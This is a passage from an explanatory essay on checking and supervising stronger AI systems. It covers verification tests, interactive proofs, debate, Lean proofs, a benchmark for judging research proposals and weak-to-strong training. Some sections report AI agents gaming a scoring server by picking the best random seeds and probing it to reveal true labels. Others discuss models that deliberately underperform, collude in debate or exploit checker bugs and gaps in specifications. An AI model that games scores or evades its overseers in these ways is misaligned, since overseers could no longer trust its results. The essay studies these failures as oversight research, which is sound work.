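The last entry of *C* should be 50. The reviewer will pick one of four vectors, each equally likely.

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
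| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The test catches any wrong product at least half the time. If an entry of *C* is wrong, switching the random digit that multiplies it from 0 to 1, while the other digits stay fixed, changes the gap between the two sides in that row, so the gap can't be zero both times. After 20 runs with fresh vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in a million.

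For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications. Each run of the test takes about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup>, so 20 runs take less than a hundredth as many, and the saving grows with the size of the matrices.

The guarantee covers every possible error, including one that a far more skilled agent planted on purpose, and the reviewer doesn't need to know how the agent works. But the reviewer must keep the vector secret until the agent has handed over *C*. An agent that knew the vector would be (1, 0) could put its error in the second column, where the check would miss it.

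Nobody has proved that checking an answer is easier than finding one for the logic puzzles that make network verification hard. Whether it is easier is the P versus NP question. Most complexity theorists expect a large gap in difficulty, but the gap is smaller than many of them assumed. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with their size. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, an announcement from October 2026, includes the result that this hypothesis is false.

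### Questioning an all-powerful prover

The agent can prove to the reviewer that a logic puzzle has a solution by showing the solution, but it may have no short proof that a puzzle has none. Many safety claims are also negative, such as the claim that no input makes a network's output exceed some limit.

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a way to check such claims by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* who has limited time, can toss coins, and doesn't trust the prover. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability.

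A colour-blind person can use this method to check a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the colours were the same, the friend could only guess, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

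Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to question a prover about how many solutions a logic puzzle has. Take the puzzle "*x* or *y*", where each unknown is 0 or 1. The formula

$$g(x,y)=x+y-xy$$

equals 1 if *x* and *y* solve the puzzle and 0 if they don't. Its four values add up to 3, but suppose a dishonest prover claims that they add up to 4. Both sides keep only remainders after dividing by 101.

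1. The verifier asks for a formula for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1). The correct answer is *x* + 1, whose values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 3. To get 4, the prover sends something else, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11, so the prover must now defend the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 11. The true sum is 6.
3. The verifier asks for a formula for *g*(5, *y*). The correct one is 5 − 4*y*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so the prover sends 5 + *y* instead.
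4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7. The prover's formula gives 12. The verifier works out *g*(5, 7) directly, gets −23, which is the same as 78 when only remainders count, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each false formula is right for at most one of the 101 numbers. The prover therefore escapes detection with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2%, and the verifier can make this much smaller by using a larger prime. Bigger puzzles need more complicated formulas. A puzzle with 300 unknowns has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible solutions, but checking it takes only 300 rounds.

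Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that interactive proofs can settle when the verifier works in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether White can force a win in a chess-like game on a board of any size, if the rules limit the number of moves. Even a verifier who could not find or predict any of White's moves could therefore become almost certain that White can force a win.

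This protection doesn't weaken as the prover gets stronger. In the example, a prover a billion times as capable would have the same 2% chance of escaping.

### Limiting the prover's work

Even an honest prover in these protocols may need more computation than any real agent can do. To send the first formula for a puzzle with 300 unknowns, it may have to add up 2<sup>299</sup> terms for each value of the first unknown.

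In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol for *delegated computation*, in which a weak verifier hands a job to a strong prover and checks the result. The prover needs only polynomially more work than the job takes. The verifier's work grows mainly with the length of the input and the *depth* of the computation, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. The protocol applies the kind of questioning described above to one layer of the computation at a time. It reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and continues back to the input, which the verifier can check directly.

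A neural network suits this method fairly well because each layer does a huge number of multiplications that could all happen at once. The method helps little with the scrambling function from the first section, because each step of that function depends on the result of the previous one.

A verifier who uses this protocol learns only that somebody ran a particular program correctly. For example, a customer could in principle check that a company had answered a question with the model it promised and not a cheaper one. But if the promised model writes a route planner with a back door, the check won't reveal it, because the back door is part of the model's correct output.

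### Debate before a weaker judge

Nobody knows how to translate the question of whether a route planner will serve the company well from English into formulas like *g*. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed checking answers with an opponent instead of algebra. In a *debate*, two strong systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. One copy of the coding agent might argue that the planner is safe, and another might point to a line that ignores the height of bridges. The judge might never have found that line, but can read it and see the problem.

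Irving and colleagues analysed debate by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. By itself, this judge can solve only the problems in P, the class of problems such algorithms can solve. If a strong system proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can settle the problems in NP. If an opponent can reply, the judge can also settle whether some move works against every reply. More rounds extend this to longer sequences of moves and replies. With polynomially many rounds and the best possible play on both sides, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, as interactive proofs can.

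Debate can also settle a dispute about a long computation. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a program that takes a billion steps. The judge asks both for the program's state after half a billion steps. If their answers match, the dispute is about the second half, and otherwise it is about the first. Each such question halves the disputed part, so after about 30 questions the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

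Unlike an interactive proof, debate protects the judge only if the honest debater is good enough to expose the dishonest one. Two copies of the same agent are equally skilled, but they may overlook the same flaw. They might also cooperate to hide a flaw, although the rules reward each for beating the other.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a skilled, honest debater who knows that the opponent is wrong may be unable to show where the error is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, and in 2020 they described this as the *obfuscated-argument problem*. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many steps so that one is wrong but neither debater can find it.

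One example is a debate about whether a 600-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but has to guess which one, with a 0.1% chance of being right. If the guess is right, the dishonest debater can divide that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and the honest debater has to guess again.

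The judge can't reject an argument just because an opponent says it has a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. In this example the judge could run the fast test, but most questions don't have one.

Two later designs make the honest side's task easier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness of the original theory, which assumes that the honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In the paper's protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The protocols also work for AI systems that make random choices.

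The added assumption is that somebody can write down a procedure for answering the question in a reasonable number of steps, each simple enough for a person to judge. Both debaters follow this procedure, so the honest one knows what every step should look like and can point out a wrong one. For the 600-digit number, the procedure could be the fast test, and the 1,000 ranges would never come up. But an agent may judge that a route planner is safe because it resembles thousands of programs the agent saw in training, and nobody knows how to write that judgement down as a list of simple steps.

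The second design, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Those estimates imply one false claim on average, which is enough to cast doubt on the whole argument. To win, the prover would have to show which estimates are wrong, but it doesn't know where the factor is either. The estimator assigns probabilities to facts it doesn't know, as the logical inductor does when it gives each unknown digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7.

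This design adds an assumption of *stability*, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the steps must not change the conclusion. Suppose an honest prover's argument has 1,000 true steps, all necessary. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9% and treats the steps as independent, it gives the conclusion a probability of only 37%. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that can tolerate some doubt about each step, for example because several lines of evidence support the same conclusion. Many mathematical proofs can't tolerate this doubt, because one wrong line can invalidate them.

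### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first experiments on reading comprehension, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about stories they didn't have time to read in full. They found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer the questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used the same set of questions but allowed longer debates. The judges could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it and the judges could ask questions. The judges gave probabilities, so they could express doubt when a debate was confusing. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single *consultant*, an expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with language models as debaters. Without help, weaker models were right 48% of the time and humans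 60%. When they judged debates, these figures rose to 76% and 88%.

In the successful experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge hadn't seen, so an honest debater could often win by quoting it. Quotations help a code reviewer much less, because the reviewer can already read the whole program but lacks the skill to understand it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to the reviewer's situation. One model answered coding and logic problems, a second criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers could then check the verdict by running a program. Debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

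Debate made no difference in two of the pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at recognising right answers, within the margin of error. The judges also checked the answers less often after a critic had spoken, by tens of percentage points. A human reviewer might do the same after reading a confident report from a second agent.

The judges did about as well when the researchers removed the rebuttals. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost. One answer and one critique reach only slightly beyond NP, and the theory's more ambitious claim depends on many rounds, so these experiments provide little evidence about it.

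*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which two models that disagreed tried to resolve their disagreement together, step by step, before a judge decided. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average and worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed solution than to choose between two sophisticated arguments, whereas stronger judges learn from the conflict. These figures come from a single pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The method also gives up some of debate's protection, because two models that make the same mistake have no disagreement to resolve.

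A judge may also answer correctly after a debate because they already knew the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore accounts for judges' beliefs before the debate. It also tests groups of judges as well as individuals. It found that debate improved people's judgments but not those of weaker models overall. Results varied between individual models. In an analysis that didn't adjust for prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. That fall could be due to chance, since a fall that large would occur about 7% of the time if debate had no effect.

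The two models were almost equally accurate before the debate, so a judge's accuracy alone doesn't show whether debate will help it. A company would have to test its own judge on problems with known answers and retest it as the debaters improve, because whether debate helps also depends on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge.

### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer program can check a stronger system's proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

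On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture is roughly that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the proof had been formalized in the proof assistant Lean by the next day, and OpenAI published both the original and the Lean version.

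Here a fairly simple program checked work that experts had been unable to do for 35 years. It can't do original mathematics, and it doesn't need to predict how a model will approach a problem.

People don't need to understand the proof either. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in early October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs, though some came with Lean certificates. One of the proofs was of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards for many years. She told Aaronson that it felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

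Checking in Lean also matters because AI's written proofs can contain ordinary mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three because of a sign error, all from the group without Lean code. Xena adds that readers should test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that for many of these papers nobody has yet done so systematically. Lean's checker has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and an AI system rewarded for passing the checker has an incentive to find such bugs.

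A correct certificate can still mislead someone who misreads the theorem. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) warns that a certificate shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not that the statement means what the reader thinks. Suppose a company wants a proof that its route planner never makes anyone drive for more than 11 hours. Somebody writes the requirement in Lean as "11 minus the hours driven is at least 0", using natural numbers. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 11 − 20 = 0. The requirement is therefore true of every schedule, including one with 20 hours of driving, and an agent can prove it without limiting anyone's hours.

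When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may also change the argument until Lean accepts it. The Lean version can then prove the theorem even though the written argument contains a mistake. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. This mismatch matters to anyone who plans to learn from the written proof, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

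Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. A mathematician can still carefully read the statement of a single theorem, which is usually far shorter than its proof.

### Choosing between research proposals

No such checker exists for deciding which safety research a company should fund. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for such research. That ability could matter a great deal if companies use AI to do the research, because somebody has to decide which ideas to pursue.

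Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, the preferences of those who reported strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree about which proposal in these pairs was better 77% of the time.

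The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. The other 18 models weren't clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agent ability.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of judgement. If 19 models guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, the best score would be about 60% on average. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

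The models also made identifiable mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with the label on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people.

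A proof of the local smoothing conjecture is easier to check than a choice between two research proposals, though it was surely harder to produce. A computer can check a proof one step at a time, while a proposal's value depends on experiments that nobody has run. The labels in TASTE record which proposals researchers preferred, and the researchers could be wrong about which project would have succeeded. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them, and its score would not distinguish those disagreements from mistakes.

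### Checked programs and future actions

A reviewer who has checked 1,000 of the agent's programs can make only a statistical forecast about the next one, and so has to check that one too. If the agent types commands into a live server, the reviewer has to check each command before it runs, which leaves little time for a debate.

A reviewer can predict how a program will behave by checking a proof about it. If the agent supplies a valid proof that its route planner never assigns a shift of more than 11 hours, the reviewer can predict that no future run will break this limit. The prediction covers only the planner, not the agent that wrote it. Löb's theorem limits what such proofs can establish about an agent's successors.

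The company also wants the planner to serve its customers well, but nobody can state that goal in Lean. The reviewer can write down parts of it, such as a limit on hours or a rule that every parcel reaches its address, but a skilled agent can exploit gaps in written rules as it can in tests.

An agent can also keep trying until a bad program gets through. Suppose a human judge approves 5% of dangerous programs, and the agent may submit a new version after each rejection. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 dangerous versions gets through is 79%. With Freivalds' test, a few dozen more runs make the chance of a mistake so small that even a million attempts would almost certainly fail. A human judge who keeps reading the same kind of program is likely to repeat the same mistake, and an agent that finds that mistake can exploit it every time.

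## Training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor

A reviewer who sometimes misjudges programs may still be able to teach a stronger model to judge them. Suppose the reviewer labels a few thousand existing programs as safe or dangerous, with some mistakes, and developers train a strong model on those labels to judge new programs. The reviewer doesn't have to predict what the coding agent will write, because the programs being labelled already exist. *Weak-to-strong generalization* happens when a model trained this way becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

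If the strong model already represents the difference between safe and dangerous programs, the labels only have to indicate which distinction the reviewer has in mind. For example, a tourist might point out twelve "ducks" to an ornithologist, of which ten are ducks and two are coots, a different family of waterbird. The ornithologist will probably realise that the tourist means ducks, and will identify them better than the tourist from then on. But "small birds that swim" fits all twelve labels, and an ornithologist who cared only about matching the tourist would use that category instead.

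### The performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues measure success by comparing three models. The weak supervisor learns a task from true labels and then labels new examples. The strong student learns from the supervisor's labels. A second copy of the strong model learns from true labels, and its accuracy is the *ceiling*. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

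If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

The PGR alone doesn't show how often the student is wrong. In this example, the student is still wrong a quarter of the time. If the supervisor were right 98% of the time and the ceiling model 99.8%, a student with a PGR of 0.5 would be wrong only 1.1% of the time.

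### GPT-2-level supervision of GPT-4

The first experiments, in 2023, used OpenAI models from about the level of GPT-2 up to GPT-4. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at GPT-2's level. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, although they were trained only to reproduce the supervisors' labels.

Burns and colleagues got better results by adding a *confidence term* to the training objective, which strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

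Results were weaker on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. Adding intermediate models, each of which learned from the one before, improved the chess results. It did not help with reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several responses people will prefer. Developers use these *reward models* to train chatbots from human feedback. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging for oversight, because judging responses is much closer to the reviewer's job than solving chess puzzles is.

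Longer training often made the student less accurate. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling tended to rise and then fall before the student had seen every example once, because it had started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels.

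Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be easier than supervising a model that surpasses people. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would make a human supervisor's mistakes easy to copy. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small language models. Second, GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well. A model that surpasses people will have abilities that nobody demonstrated in its training text, and these may be harder to draw out. In one small experiment on the second problem, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised models that had learned from images without any labels, and the students still did much better than AlexNet.

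### The misfit theorem

These experiments didn't show why a student would be more accurate than the labels it learns from. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) found conditions that guarantee this improvement and determined how large it is.

Suppose there are only two programs to score for danger. Their true scores are 1 and 0, which we can plot as the point (1, 0). The supervisor's scores are (0.7, 0.4). The student's internal representation makes it score the second program 0 whatever the labels are, so training can move it only along the horizontal axis. Training takes it to the point on that axis closest to the supervisor's labels, which is (0.7, 0).

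| Comparison | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Supervisor and truth | 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 |
| Student and truth | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| Student and supervisor's labels | 0.4² = 0.16 |

The last figure is the *misfit*, the student's error on the labels it was supposed to learn. The student's true error is lower than the supervisor's by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which equals the misfit. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the three points form a right-angled triangle.

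Charikar and colleagues prove the general version,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit},$$

when errors are average squared differences and training finds the best fit to the weak labels. The functions that the student can learn must also form a *convex* set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is in the set too, and the set must contain the truth.

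The proof uses the triangle formed by the student, the truth and the weak labels. Since the set is convex and contains the truth, the student can move in a straight line towards the truth without leaving the set. If the triangle's angle at the student were less than 90°, a small step along that line would bring the student closer to the weak labels. But the student is already the closest point in the set to the weak labels, so the angle is at least 90°. The square of the side from the weak labels to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which is the theorem.

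The gain disappears when the student can represent the supervisor's error. If the supervisor's labels are (0.7, 0), they lie on the horizontal axis, so the student copies them exactly. The misfit is zero, and both have an error of 0.09. A more flexible student, free to choose both scores, would also copy (0.7, 0.4) exactly. More flexibility therefore helps if the student needs it to represent the truth, but hurts if it lets the student copy the supervisor's mistakes.

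The set is convex if the developers train only the final linear layer of a network, but generally not if they train the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also extends it to some non-convex sets by averaging several models, with an extra error that vanishes as the number of models grows. The paper's guarantee requires an unusual training objective, which swaps the roles of the student's predictions and the labels in the standard one.

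The gain also has an upper limit. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in classification, a student can beat its supervisor by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit between them. Training reduces this misfit, so the better it succeeds, the less the student can gain. This fits the finding that students got worse with longer training.

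### When a worse supervisor is a better teacher

Suppose the company can choose between two supervisors for the student on the horizontal axis. One gives the scores (0.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. The other gives (0.8, 0.6), with an error of 0.40. If the company uses the first supervisor, the student copies its scores and has the same error of 0.25. If it uses the second, the student learns (0.8, 0), with an error of 0.04.

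Li and Cai prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) that a supervisor's accuracy can be a very poor guide to its value as a teacher, because the student learns only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Their theory assumes squared-error loss and a linear learner, and their experiments use only synthetic data.

A student has difficulty copying a supervisor's mistake if the cases it treats as similar are mostly labelled correctly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a supervisor that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word, and it learns nothing more. A student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of sentences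 corrects some of the rule's mistakes and also does reasonably well on texts that contain neither word. This student represents texts with similar meanings as close together, so to copy a wrong label it would also have to mislabel many nearby texts that the supervisor labelled correctly.

The student acquires such a representation in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter model during pretraining and 317 of another model. They trained each snapshot to judge which responses were more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. Students from the earliest snapshots did not outperform their supervisors. Students from later snapshots did, and then the improvement levelled off. The accuracy with which a simple linear probe could read the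 right answer from a snapshot's internal activity predicted its success better than its pretraining loss did.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a similar result for small two-layer networks. In their model, pretraining has narrowed the search to a small set of directions, and the weak labels are enough for the student to find the right one. The supervisor's errors still limit how precisely the student can find it.

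### Nine Claude agents and a score

AI agents have since found training methods that work much better than existing methods tuned by human researchers, at least for small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter student and a supervisor about an eighth of its size. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

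Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explain several of the agents' methods. One of them, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's own opinion. For instance, suppose the supervisor prefers response A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A are

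$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx 0.58,$$

a probability of about 37%. The student therefore learns from a corrected label that leans towards B.

The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 when the strong model judged solutions to maths problems, and 0.47 when it judged computer programs. Another reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on programs, because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate there.

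Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one that had scored 0.78. They report that the model's initial opinions about the responses were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, a strong model that gave A a 50% chance would have left the supervisor's 70% unchanged. They tried only one simple way of asking for those opinions and suspect that a better one would help.

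The agents also gamed the score. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR. Some trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random seed, and kept the one that scored highest. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the code against tests. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries in which they found them.

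Even the agents that did not cheat relied on true labels to decide which methods to keep, because the server used those labels to calculate the PGR. Nobody could build such a server for questions that only the strong model can answer.

### Errors that supervisor and student share

A student model cannot correct its supervisor's mistake if it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how much this matters with 12 pairs of supervisors and students on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how often the two models gave the same answers beyond what their accuracies would predict. The more similar the models were, the less the student gained from training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the supervisor and student, and the correlation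 was −0.35 after adjusting for them.

On average, the students were right 75.1% of the time before training and 82.5% afterwards. The supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, scored 79.2%, and the ceiling was 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46, close to the 2023 result for GPT-4. The students were also right on 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The supervisors had therefore taught them some things that the ceiling models hadn't learned from true labels, so a PGR above 1 is possible.

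Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a model supervisor will have less and less to teach a student of similar capability.

Shared mistakes also make it harder to check the student afterwards. The company might ask a second model about each program and trust the verdict whenever the two agree. If the models wrongly accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of dangerous programs, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, both accept a share

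$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 10% of dangerous programs ($p_1 = p_2 = 10\%$) and their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous programs would be accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, that share would be 3.25%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models to judge whether claims were true and found a correlation of about 0.25. For some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped little. When they used one type of probe to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe,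 the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

### Students that imitate or hold back

Suppose the reviewer labels 90% of programs correctly and misses one kind of back door every time. Training on these labels favours a student that learns to predict the reviewer's verdicts, mistakes included, because it can match all of the labels, while a student that judges the programs correctly will match only 90%. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

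In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but it may not hold when the supervisor is a person whose mistakes a large model can easily predict. If the developers then used a student that had learned to copy the reviewer's mistakes to grade the coding agent, they would reward the agent for the kinds of back doors that the reviewer misses.

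A student might also underperform on purpose. The students in these experiments had no apparent reason to do so, so the results don't show whether weak labels would draw out the abilities of a model that had one. The PGR could even hide the problem. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.9. If the strong model could have scored 95% but held back even when trained on true labels, the student has recovered only 18/35 of the gap, or about 51%.

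### Judging success without true labels

All three accuracies in the PGR require true labels. Experimenters have them because they choose tasks with known answers, but a company has none for programs its reviewers cannot judge.

The misfit can be computed without true labels because it compares the student only with the supervisor. But it equals the gain in the earlier example only because the student could represent the truth. Suppose the true scores are (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0), while the supervisor still gives (0.7, 0.4) and the student still learns (0.7, 0). The misfit is again 0.16, but the supervisor's error is now 0.09 and the student's is 0.25. Training increased the error by 0.16 instead of reducing it by that amount, because the student replaced the supervisor's correct score of 0.4 with 0. The labels, the student and the misfit are the same in both cases, so someone who didn't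 know the truth couldn't use them to tell whether training had helped.

Li and Cai prove that, in general, even unlimited unlabelled data is not enough to tell whether training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor will help. Adding a modest number of correct labels makes this possible. In one of their simulations, 749 correct labels were enough to tell whether training would help in each of 256 unrelated comparisons, with a 10% chance of at least one mistake.

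Contradictions can also reveal some errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake, and we can detect it without knowing any arithmetic. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are as consistent as if they were right, so the test misses the mistake. Models that have learned to answer consistently make most of their shared mistakes this way, so the test catches fewer of their errors.

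The company could get some correct labels by having experts spend a week on each of a few hundred programs, or by using old programs whose faults people have since found. These labels would cover only faults that people can eventually find. A student could do well on all of them and still copy the reviewer's wrong verdict on a program with a back door that nobody has noticed.

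## Success rates of weaker overseers, singly and in chains

A weak model can also oversee a strong one by watching for misconduct, without training it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works when the strong model tries to get past its overseer. They wanted numerical failure rates like those in other dangerous industries, such as the US standard that limits the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to 1 in 10,000 per year.

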